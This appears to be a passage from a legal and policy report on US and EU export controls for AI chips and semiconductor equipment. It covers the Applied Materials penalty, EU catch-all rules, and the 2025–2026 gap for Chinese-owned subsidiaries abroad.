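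Most US controls do not apply when the subsidiary provides only services, because it is not a US person and its engineers do not export a server by repairing it. They may still need a licence for spare parts or controlled technical data they bring. They also must not service a server they know was exported illegally, since that prohibition covers foreigners too. EU law treats the repairs as technical assistance, which needs a licence only if the authorities or the company know of a forbidden use. A smuggler's customer in Malaysia could therefore get a routine maintenance contract from Rotterdam, as long as nobody there asked where the servers came from. BIS would treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but it would have to prove that the blindness was deliberate.

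### Where foreign-made equipment gets through

Moving a chip sale or even a chip factory abroad therefore changes little under US law. The US rules for chipmaking equipment, however, depend on the type of machine, the customer and the country the machine comes from.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) created two foreign direct product rules for equipment. The first covers specified advanced machines going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies even if a machine's only American connection is that it contains a chip from a factory with US equipment. CSIS concluded that effectively every chip in the world meets this condition, and almost every modern machine contains a chip. The second rule covers a wider range of equipment, but only for factories that make advanced chips and for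 certain companies on the Entity List.

BIS deliberately created the largest gap in its controls. Its *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024) lists 33 countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. The specified licence requirements do not apply to foreign-made machines from these countries, and the ally's own law governs instead. Because the exclusion depends on country rather than ownership, an American company's factory in Germany appears to benefit just as a German company's would. This is reasonable if Germany controls the same machines for the same customers. Otherwise, the US-owned factory can make sales that its parent could not make from the United States.

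South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan are not on the list, and several American toolmakers have factories there. The gap is narrower in these countries. A Singaporean factory can generally supply less advanced machines to a Chinese factory that makes older kinds of chips and is not on the Entity List, if controlled US content stays within 25 percent. Parts are even easier to supply, because the equipment rules mostly cover whole machines. Some members of Congress want to close these gaps with bills that would extend US control over equipment from allied countries.

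### Applied Materials and SMIC

The best-documented case of sales through a foreign subsidiary involves South Korea, but a Dutch subsidiary would have been in the same legal position. Applied Materials, of Santa Clara, California, is one of the world's largest makers of chipmaking equipment. It sold 180 machines to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

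The case is about ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials built their main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions, its trade-compliance staff began discussing a "dual-build" process, in which Gloucester would build the modules partway and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish and test them. On 25 September 2020, citing the risk of military use, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December.

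The first Korean shipment went out in March 2021. By June 2022 the company had sent SMIC the main equipment for 54 implanters, worth $118.45 million, without licences. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022, bringing the total to 56 violations and $126.25 million. Applied Materials was applying for licences to ship from Massachusetts over the same period. It feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while BIS considered the applications, and estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year.

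The company argued that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products, with too little US content to be subject to the EAR. Customs officials use that test to decide where goods come from, but the EAR does not contain it. BIS held that the implanters had always been American. Production had begun in Massachusetts on an order from SMIC, and nearly all the parts, including the foreign ones, had been sent from there to Korea. Because the machines were not Korean products, the 25 percent limit did not apply.

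In February 2026 Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and, according to BIS, the legal maximum. The company must also have its China exports audited for two years, and BIS suspended a three-year ban on its export privileges on condition that it complies. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed related investigations.

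BIS named the Korean subsidiary as a respondent alongside its parent. Because the goods were American, BIS did not need to show that the subsidiary was a US person. The same reasoning would apply to a Dutch company that finished American machines in Eindhoven.

Nobody could safely operate an implanter without an enclosure and an automated unit for loading wafers, which Applied Materials made in Asia and shipped to SMIC from Singapore. BIS accepted that these were foreign-made and outside the EAR, even though SMIC was on the Entity List and they went into the same machines. Over the same years, the company also kept supplying SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed, and BIS did not object.

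The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test* that BIS gave no clear standard for when a product becomes foreign. The complaint is fair. BIS dealt with a case in which little or nothing came from outside the United States, so a company that buys half its parts in Korea still does not know whether its products count as foreign. Buying more parts there would strengthen its case that they do, which gives it an incentive that BIS can hardly have wanted to create.

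### The Siberian pipeline and the Sensor judgment

The US government once tried to control European subsidiaries because Americans owned them. After Poland's rulers declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. West European companies were supplying compressors and turbines for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made equipment with licensed American technology. The restrictions covered contracts the companies had already signed.

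European governments, including close allies of Reagan's, refused to cooperate. The European Community protested that the measures broke international law, and Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid several companies from complying. In August 1982, France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, to deliver the compressors it had built. When the first of them left Le Havre, the Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

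The dispute also reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company that belonged to a Houston group, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones. The geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, were going to the Soviet Union. Sensor said the American rules prevented it from delivering them. On 17 September 1982, the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered it to deliver anyway, with a penalty of 10,000 guilders for each day of delay.

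The judge reasoned that Sensor was Dutch because it was organised under Dutch law, and that a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States recognised this. The United States therefore could not regulate Sensor as one of its own nationals. The judge also could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to Russia would have direct and unlawful effects on American territory.

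People sometimes cite *Sensor* as if it protected European subsidiaries from US export controls in general. It was a ruling in summary proceedings by a single judge, and it concerned goods that did not come from the United States. A Dutch subsidiary could cite it with some confidence if BIS tried to regulate a wholly European product because of its American shareholders. It would be on much weaker ground with a server from Texas. The H100 is somewhere in between: it is made in Taiwan, but with American designs and machines, and the judge had no reason to consider a rule of that kind. (The 1982 restrictions on licensees of American technology are its closest ancestor.)

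Winning in The Hague might not help the company much. BIS can still cut a foreign firm off from US exports, as the Commerce Department did to Dresser France, and a server maker cannot stay in business without American chips.

### What the EU blocking statute covers

The EU has a law against foreign rules of this type, Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute. The Council adopted it in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, prevents courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses those laws cause. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the foreign law can ask the Commission for permission to comply.

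The blocking statute protects and binds companies organised in the EU, so it covers the Rotterdam subsidiary despite its American parent, but it would not cover a branch office of the parent. The statute's annex, which the Commission revised in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, lists American laws on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR or any of the chip controls on China. The subsidiary can therefore follow the BIS licence requirement and refuse to sell H100s to a Chinese buyer without breaking the statute, although the buyer might still sue for breach of contract. The Commission can add the EAR to the annex. The subsidiary would then break American law if it ignored BIS, and EU law if it obeyed BIS without the Commission's permission.

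## Rules against military use when the item or buyer is not listed

Under the 2025 text of Annex I, the Rotterdam distributor can normally send A100 servers to Shanghai without an EU licence, because the chip is too slow to be listed. It may still need a licence if the servers are for military work. A rule that requires a licence for unlisted goods based on their intended use or user is called a catch-all control. The EU has no counterpart to the Entity List, so catch-alls are its main legal tool for keeping unlisted chips from a military-linked buyer.

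Catch-all controls also cover new goods that are not yet on the control lists. Most changes to Annex I come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, and Russia has used its membership to block new controls on emerging technologies (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*, 2026). Officials can apply a catch-all without waiting for the members to agree on a listing.

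### The uses that trigger Article 4

Article 4 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation contains the main catch-all. An unlisted item can need a licence if it is or may be intended, even partly, for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- a military end use, if the purchasing country or the destination is under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that somebody exported from the member state illegally.

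The wording on weapons of mass destruction covers any use "in connection with" developing, producing, handling or storing them, in any country. A server for training a model that designs nerve agents would therefore be covered in Malaysia as well as in China.

"Military end use" covers only three things: building the item into goods on the member states' military lists; using it as production, test or analytical equipment, or as a component of such equipment, to develop, produce or maintain those goods; and using unfinished products in a plant that makes those goods. The user's identity does not matter. A civilian engineering firm's use of servers to test a missile's guidance system is a military end use, but the Chinese army's use of the same servers to run its payroll is not.

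### Whether training a model counts

Suppose a data-centre company in Shanghai buys the A100 servers and rents them to an army research institute. If the institute uses them to simulate airflow over a new fighter aircraft, the servers are fairly clearly analytical equipment for developing a military item. This is true even if the company also has civilian customers, because partial military use is enough.

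Training an AI model is harder to classify, and the answer depends on whether the finished model is a military item. The EU's common military list includes some software, such as that specially designed for military command and intelligence systems. A model that sorts intercepted radio signals for the army could well meet that description, and the servers used to train it would then be equipment for developing a military item. "Production equipment" can reasonably include a machine that produces model weights, although the drafters probably had machine tools and test benches in mind, since the definition is almost unchanged from the 2009 regulation.

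A general-purpose chatbot is not on the military list, even if the army trains it and uses it to plan deliveries. Running a finished model is also mostly outside the definition of military use, which covers developing, producing and maintaining military items but not operating them. An official could argue that servers in a command centre are part of a military system, but that argument is much weaker for servers in a commercial data centre that the army uses over the internet.

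Location causes a bigger problem. If the same institute rents A100s in Kuala Lumpur from a Malaysian company, both the purchasing country and the destination are Malaysia, which is not under an arms embargo. The military trigger then does not apply, even if the distributor knows that the Chinese army will use every chip. (If the group in Beijing signed the purchase contract itself, China might count as the purchasing country, but the regulation does not define the term.)

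### Whether China is under an arms embargo

The military trigger applies even to a direct sale to Shanghai only if China is under an arms embargo as the regulation defines it. The embargo must come from a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Neither the OSCE nor the Security Council has imposed one on China. The only remaining candidate is a declaration that the European Council, the meeting of EU heads of government, adopted in Madrid on 27 June 1989, three weeks after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing.

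The 1989 Madrid Declaration called on member states to stop military cooperation and arms trade with China. In his US Senate testimony, *The Lifting of the EU Arms Embargo on China*, Grimmett described it as a brief political declaration with other measures such as longer visas for Chinese students. The EU Sanctions Map, an online database, also calls it a political declaration and lists no legal acts under it. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China commented in *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989 (English Text)* that no European government can effectively use the embargo to prevent arms sales.

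Article 4's military trigger, read literally, does not cover China, because a declaration is neither a decision nor a common position, and the European Council is a different body from the Council, where ministers meet. EU common positions did not exist as a legal instrument until 1993.

Member states nevertheless treat the embargo as real, though they have never agreed on its scope, according to *China*, by the Belgian peace-research institute GRIP. SIPRI's *EU arms embargo on China* singles out Britain and France for their different approaches. When Britain was a member, its government told Parliament that the ban covered lethal weapons, military aircraft, warships and equipment for internal repression (Hansard, 1998). That left room to sell a good deal of military electronics.

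Latvia enforces the arms embargo on China through its national rules and the Council's 2008 common position on arms exports, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ieroču tirdzniecības aizliegums*. This may be a way round the problem, because the common position is a binding act of the Council. But it sets criteria for arms exports to all countries and did not itself impose an embargo on China.

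If the Dutch authorities told the distributor that it needed a licence because China was under an arms embargo, they could cite decades of practice. The distributor would have the better legal argument, based on the definition of an arms embargo, but it might prefer not to sue because the same office decides on all its other licences. After leaving the EU, Britain removed the doubt by making its own list of countries for this purpose, and it added China in 2022.

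### Being told, knowing and suspecting

The exporter's duties under Article 4 also depend on how it learns of the forbidden use. If the authority informs the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for such a use, the exporter needs a licence, even if it doubts the evidence. If the exporter is itself aware of such a use, it must report this to the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Article 4 sets no deadline for that decision.

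An exporter may also have grounds for suspicion without knowing anything for certain. The regulation lets each member state decide whether this is enough to require a licence. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), published in May 2026, 16 states have adopted this stricter rule and 11 have not:

| Suspicion is enough | Suspicion is not enough |
|---|---|
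| Austria, Belgium (Flanders and Wallonia only), Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

Of the EU's five largest economies, only Italy has the stricter rule. The count of 16 may also be slightly too high. The note cites a Bulgarian law that requires a licence when an export meets the conditions of the EU articles, but its summary of that law does not mention suspicion.

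Suppose a distributor in Rotterdam receives an order for A100 servers from a new customer in Shanghai. The customer declines the usual installation service and gives an address next door to an aerospace institute, so the distributor has reason to suspect a military use but does not know of one. Assuming that China counts as embargoed, the distributor would need a licence only if the Dutch authorities told it that it needed one. A company in Antwerp with the same suspicion would need a licence from the Flemish authorities even without being told.

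The Dutch rules are stricter for brokers, who need a licence even for unlisted goods if the goods are or may be for an Article 4 use. Fifteen member states have extended their brokering controls to unlisted goods in some form, and 17 can stop such goods in transit, though Belgium again only in part. Only seven have extended their controls on technical assistance in this way, and the Dutch version covers only weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Germany reported none of these extensions.

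Article 4 requires some exchange of information. A state that imposes a licence requirement must tell its customs officers, and normally the other states and the Commission. Before approving an export, an authority must check whether other states have refused similar ones, including exports of unlisted goods. This makes it harder for an exporter to get a refused sale approved in another state, but only if somebody applied for a licence.

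### National lists that other states can use

Article 9 lets a member state ban exports of unlisted goods, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. This avoids both the embargo problem and the narrow definition of military end use. The state must notify the Commission, which publishes the measure. If the Netherlands put the A100 on its own list, the distributor would need a Dutch licence, and no official would have to show that the buyer was military.

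The Commission's July 2026 compilation of national control lists has entries from only three countries, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). Spain's entries include chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, while the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment. Finland's list covers high-performance chips, such as GPUs (the type Nvidia makes) and TPUs (Google's AI processors), along with related computers and technology. These lists apply to every destination outside the EU unless an entry specifies otherwise.

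Article 10 lets other member states use a published list, but only case by case. The authority must inform the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. If Finland's entry covers the A100, Dutch officials could use it to require a licence for a shipment to the army's landlord in Kuala Lumpur. They would need to know about the shipment, but they would not need an arms embargo or a link to a specific weapon.

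Article 10 therefore lets one concerned government help the other 26, but it does not create a common control. A Finnish exporter needs a licence for any item on the Finnish list, while a Dutch exporter of the same item needs one only after a Dutch official has contacted the company.

### The American rules on military users

The main American catch-all, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, requires a licence if the seller knows that an item is intended, even partly, for a military end use in China or for a Chinese military end user. BIS normally refuses these licences. The rule covers everything subject to the EAR when the destination is Russia or Belarus, but for China it covers only a set list of those items, including many ordinary chips and computers below the thresholds for AI chips.

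The American definition of military end use, unlike the EU's, includes anything that supports or contributes to the operation of military equipment. The American rule also covers military end users, whatever they do with the goods. These include the armed forces, the national police, most government intelligence organisations, and any company whose activities are intended to support military end uses. Servers for the Chinese army's payroll would therefore need a licence if they were on the rule's list of items.

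The rule also seems to cover the army institute that rents servers in Kuala Lumpur, because it applies to items intended for a Chinese military end user "wherever located". Users outside China count only if BIS has named them, but the institute is in China. The rule would apply only if the seller knew about the rental. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign data-centre company can need a licence if the seller knows that the company will train AI models for a Chinese customer's military-intelligence work or for weapons of mass destruction.

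A separate rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers every item subject to the EAR, even keyboards. Its definition of a military-intelligence end user, which PocketLaw's page of the same title reproduces, includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services.

BIS names some military end users on its Military End-User List, which is separate from the Entity List and restricts fewer items. The August 2026 version, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*, contains about 70 organisations, all in mainland China or Hong Kong. Most are aerospace companies that BIS added in December 2020, but the list also includes an oceanography institute and Hong Kong's Government Flying Service. It has hardly any computing companies, so it is of little help to someone selling AI servers. It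 also leaves out some military end users in China, and BIS does not excuse a seller who fails to recognise an unlisted one.

### The supercomputer rule

The supercomputer end-use rule covers civilian machines, such as a weather bureau's, as well as military ones. A seller needs a licence to supply a wide range of chips, computers and electronic parts if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China or another Group D:5 country, or be used to build or maintain one.

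BIS's definition of a supercomputer has a threshold of 200,000 trillion operations per second for 32-bit arithmetic, in addition to the 64-bit one. The 32-bit threshold matters for AI chips, which are often weak at 64-bit arithmetic. About 4,500 Nvidia H20s in one building would exceed it. When the US government restricted the H20, its stated concern was that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

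A seller may find it easier to learn how large a cluster is than what a model will be used for. If a buyer orders 600 eight-chip servers for one address, it is fairly obvious that they are for a supercomputer. But the buyer can split the order between several suppliers, so that none of them knows it is helping to build one.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | What the exporter must know | Coverage |
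|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4, weapons of mass destruction | Any use in connection with these weapons or their missiles | Notice from the authority, or own awareness, which it must report; suspicion in 16 states | All unlisted dual-use items, any country |
| EU Article 4, military end use | Building, developing, producing or maintaining military items | Same | All unlisted dual-use items, but only for countries under an arms embargo |
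| EU Article 10 | A threat to public security or human rights | Notice from the authority | Items on another member state's published list, any country |
| US military end use and user rule | Support for military items, including their operation, or a military user | Knowledge, or notice from BIS | For China, a set list of items; users outside China only if BIS has named them |
| US military-intelligence rule | Support for military intelligence, or such a user | Knowledge, or notice from BIS | Every item subject to the EAR |
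| US supercomputer rule | Use in a supercomputer, civilian or military | Knowledge, or notice from BIS | Many chips, computers and parts for China and other D:5 countries |

"Knowledge" in the American rules includes awareness of a high probability and willful blindness. The EU regulation does not define "aware", so the American standard is probably stricter than the one in Germany or the Netherlands, but less strict than a duty to act on suspicion.

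### Who should investigate the buyer

Exporters object that catch-alls require them to investigate buyers as an intelligence service would. A clerk can look up a listed chip's published speed, but to find out whether a Shanghai company supports the army, an exporter has to read Chinese company records, look into the company's customers and guess at what it has left out. In the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), BIS extended its rule to military users in China and acknowledged the extra work. It told exporters to expect "increased diligence" because civilian and military organisations in China are so closely connected.

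The burden falls mostly on honest companies. In a country without the suspicion rule, a distributor that researches its customer and finds a military contract has to report it and may lose the sale, while a competitor that doesn't do this research has nothing to report. A large chipmaker can pay for a compliance department, but a reseller with ten employees may stop selling to China, including to customers who have done nothing wrong.

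The authorities can investigate buyers themselves and notify the exporter. They have intelligence reports and records of other countries' licence refusals, which distributors cannot see, and a notice about a particular buyer leaves little room for doubt. This works well for buyers the authorities already know about but poorly for new companies, because nobody has to apply for a licence to export an unlisted chip, and officials may first hear of the sale after the servers have shipped.

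The exporter sees the order, the delivery address and the customer's odd refusal of installation. A duty to report suspicions gives it a reason to pass these details on, so the 11 states without one miss information that their own intelligence services would have trouble getting. The duty would be easier to justify if the authorities answered quickly. A small exporter that reports a doubtful order and hears nothing for three months will probably not report the next one.

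## Sales to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The catch-all rules require somebody to find out what the buyer will do with the chips, but under the headquarters test the seller only has to find out who owns the buyer. The Rotterdam distributor's sale to Kuala Lumpur needs a US licence under this test because the buyer's ultimate parent is in Beijing, even if the buyer has only civilian customers and the servers never leave Malaysia. But from May 2025 to May 2026, sellers, lawyers and US officials disagreed about whether the test still applied to the fastest chips.

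### How the gap opened

Under the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence if it had "knowledge" that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS put the test in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the rules on end users, and applied it to all chips in entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b and to computers containing them.

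In January 2025 BIS moved the ownership test for the faster chips, those in 3A090.a, from section 744.23 into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6. It presumably saw no need for a separate test when nearly every foreign buyer would need a licence anyway. The test for the slower chips, those in 3A090.b, stayed in section 744.23. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

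A seller could read this in two ways. If BIS had stopped enforcing the whole rule, it had also stopped enforcing the headquarters test for the faster chips, because section 744.23 no longer mentioned them. If it had stopped enforcing only what was new in the rule, the test still applied, because it dated from 2023. Under the first reading, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would, absurdly, have needed a licence for a slow 3A090.b chip but not for a B200, which is more than seven times as fast. Yet this reading fits what BIS told companies at the time. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS said it had instructed its officials not to enforce "the rule". A year later, BIS described the same announcement as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements".

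Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took the first view. Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* quotes him as arguing that "all of this was legal" because BIS had never updated its regulations to show what it was enforcing. That slightly overstates the case. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026, so a seller who shipped B200s to the subsidiary without a licence or an exception was breaking the rule as written. BIS had only promised not to punish anyone. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not sent the notices required to put even that policy into effect. Still, a company that relied on the announcement could fairly complain that nobody had told it which part of the rule survived.

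The government does not seem to have known either. Hawkins reported for Bloomberg on 5 June 2026, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, that Trump officials had spent the previous week arguing about what their policy had been for the previous year. When Bloomberg asked whether BIS had issued "any other written communication" confirming the loophole, an official said the agency was reviewing its records. The word "other" suggests that at least one such document exists. If so, it would be very useful to any seller that BIS tried to penalise.

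### The guidance of 31 May 2026

In late May, an anonymous paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters. That Sunday, BIS published a one-page document, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS had been asked whether it was still enforcing the headquarters test for the faster chips, and it answered "yes".

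BIS explained that its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement applies only to buyers with no headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Sellers then asked whether the guidance also covered the ".z" paragraphs for products with encryption functions. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covers 3A090.a chips and all other advanced computing items that contain them. A company therefore cannot avoid the headquarters test by buying a finished server, even one that the control list classifies as an encryption product. The slower chips still needed a licence under section 744.23.

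How careful a seller has to be depends on which section applies. Section 744.23 applies only if the seller has knowledge of the buyer's headquarters or parent. As Hogan Lovells points out, section 742.6 imposes strict liability, so BIS can penalise a seller who lacked that knowledge. Under that section, the Rotterdam distributor could have broken the law by accident if it checked the Malaysian company and its Singaporean owner but missed the group in Beijing. Baker McKenzie describes the effect of the 2025 announcement as a return to the 2023 end-user control, but BIS's guidance cites section 742.6.

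BIS also left it unclear whether a buyer can have more than one ultimate parent, a question that Baker McKenzie notes companies have been asking since 2023. Suppose a Chinese group and a Malaysian group each own half of a data-centre company. The company fails the test if both count as ultimate parents, but if only one can count, it is unclear which. The guidance adds to the uncertainty by using the plural "ultimate parent companies" at one point.

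### Why existing data centres could keep running

The EAR's ban on knowingly servicing illegally exported items also covers using and storing them. After reading the guidance, data-centre operators could have concluded that the ban applied to their own chips and that they had to switch them off. BIS therefore added that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips.

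McGuire took this as an admission that the shipments had happened. The relief covers only chips that an operator already has, and it does not rule out action against the companies that sold them. The guidance also refers readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which BIS probably would not have included if it thought every past sale was lawful. BIS did not define "bona fide operators", so a Chinese-owned company that bought thousands of Blackwell chips during the gap could not be sure that it qualified.

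### How many chips went to subsidiaries

Nobody has published a count. The only estimate, in the hundreds of thousands, comes from an unnamed person in the chip industry whom Freifeld and Potkin describe as having deep knowledge of the supply chain. They do not explain how the source arrived at the figure or which chips it includes.

Other outlets repeated the estimate, which can make it look better supported than it is. Quartz (2026) credits Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* attributes the same range to a South China Morning Post source, who is probably the same person. The article also suggests that the gap could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The gap could explain part of the rise, but American cloud companies and locally owned data centres also buy chips there, and smugglers send some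 chips on to China.

If the estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips is right, the low end would be about 200,000. If all of those were B200s, they would equal about 455,000 H100s by total processing performance. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Chinese companies may therefore have obtained about two-thirds as much computing power through their subsidiaries in one year as through several years of smuggling. But the figure for subsidiaries rests on one person's impression, whereas Epoch AI based its range on indictments and investigative reporting and published its uncertainty.

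The gap may also have let subsidiaries order chips they designed themselves. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that officials worried Chinese companies could legally have AI chips made at TSMC. McGuire complained that the May guidance did not clarify whether BIS was enforcing the rule requiring TSMC to investigate such orders. There is no estimate of how many chips Chinese companies obtained this way.

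### Lawful sales, disputed sales and smuggling

Chips reached Chinese companies outside China in several ways, only some of them illegal. The table assumes that the destination is Malaysia and that no licence exception applies.

| Transaction | Position under US law |
|---|---|
| Any controlled chips to a Chinese-owned subsidiary, with a BIS licence | Lawful |
| 3A090.a chips to a Chinese-owned subsidiary without a licence, May 2025 to May 2026 | Disputed |
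| The same sale after 31 May 2026 | Illegal |
| 3A090.b chips to a Chinese-owned subsidiary without a licence, if the seller knows of the Chinese parent | Illegal since November 2023 |
| Chips to a locally owned data centre that rents them to a Chinese company, before November 2026 | Generally treated as lawful; BIS now questions some past cases |
| Chips that a buyer sends on to China without a licence | Illegal (smuggling) |

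Chips bought in a disputed sale can later be smuggled. If the Malaysian subsidiary bought B200s openly in August 2025 and shipped them to Beijing in October, the shipment was illegal whichever reading of the AI Diffusion Rule is correct. The subsidiary had much less reason to ship them than a smuggler does, because its parent could use the chips over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia.

On 2 June 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced American chips reach Chinese companies through outdated export rules, according to The Next Web. BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole* reports that the senators wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

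A spokesperson for the Commerce Department's BIS told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". According to a reader's comment below the Tom's Hardware article, Nvidia similarly told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing because the rule was already in force. This defence is awkward for both BIS and Nvidia, because it would mean that any company that sold Blackwell chips to Chinese subsidiaries without licences was breaking the law, and that BIS let it happen for a year. The alternative is that the test did not apply throughout because BIS had removed it without noticing.

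China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). The trade lawyers and industry insiders Liu spoke to expected a much smaller effect than the ministry implied, since the restriction was not really new.

### A Chinese-owned buyer in Germany

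Most reporting on the gap has been about Malaysia and Singapore, but the headquarters test applies in Europe too. For example, it would apply if a Frankfurt company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing ordered twenty H100 servers from a distributor's warehouse in Rotterdam.

The sale normally needs no Dutch or German licence, because the servers stay inside the EU. The EU Dual-Use Regulation requires licences for transfers between member states only for a short list of sensitive items, such as certain nuclear goods and stealth technology, and AI chips are not on it. The distributor must state on its commercial documents that the servers are subject to controls if they leave the EU. A member state can require a licence if the seller knows that the goods will go on to a destination outside the EU without being processed on the way. Otherwise, no official has to review the order, regardless of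 who owns the Frankfurt company.

When a distributor trucks servers from Rotterdam to a customer in Frankfurt whose parent company is in Beijing, US law treats the delivery as a re-export and requires a licence. It would not require one if the customer were German-owned. If the distributor kept the servers in Hamburg instead, the delivery would be a transfer within one country, and Hogan Lovells notes that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned customers covers those transfers too.

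The distributor has to find out for itself who owns the customer. The German commercial register normally shows who holds the shares in a private limited company, but the shareholder may be a Luxembourg company owned by another in the Cayman Islands. German and Dutch customs officers will not help, since they have no EU rule to enforce and there is no customs check at the border. BIS therefore depends almost entirely on the distributor to stop the sale.

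When the servers leave the EU, the Frankfurt company becomes the exporter and applies to the German authorities for a licence. They can treat its ownership as evidence of a risk of diversion, but no EU rule requires them to refuse the licence because the parent is Chinese. The table uses the 2025 text of Annex I, which lists the H100 but not the A100.

| Shipment | EU licence | US licence |
|---|---|---|
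| H100 servers from Rotterdam to the Chinese-owned company in Frankfurt | Normally no | Yes |
| H100 servers from Rotterdam to a German-owned company in Frankfurt | Normally no | Normally no |
| H100 servers from Frankfurt to the Chinese-owned company's own site in Zurich | General authorisation EU001 appears to cover it | Yes |
| H100 servers from Frankfurt to its site in Kuala Lumpur | Yes | Yes |
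| H100 servers from Frankfurt to its parent in Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| A100 servers from Frankfurt to its parent in Beijing | Normally no | Yes |

The shipment to Kuala Lumpur would need a US licence even without the Chinese parent, because of the November 2026 requirement for Malaysia.

A100 servers can go from a Dutch warehouse to a Chinese-owned company in Germany and then to China without an EU licence at either step, unless a catch-all control or a national list applies.

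### Renting instead of buying

The Frankfurt company may not need to own servers, because it can rent H100s from a German-owned data centre, send its training data over the internet and download the finished model. Its parent in Beijing can do the same from China. Renting is nearly as good as owning the chips for training a model, though the data centre's operator can end the contract.

Before November 2026, US law largely allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips, and it didn't limit how many a civilian company could rent. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on renting. The main exceptions concerned military uses. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS's May 2025 warning about chips for military AI models also covered US persons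 who support the training of such models. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* interpreted the warning as putting cloud providers on notice about customers headquartered in China.

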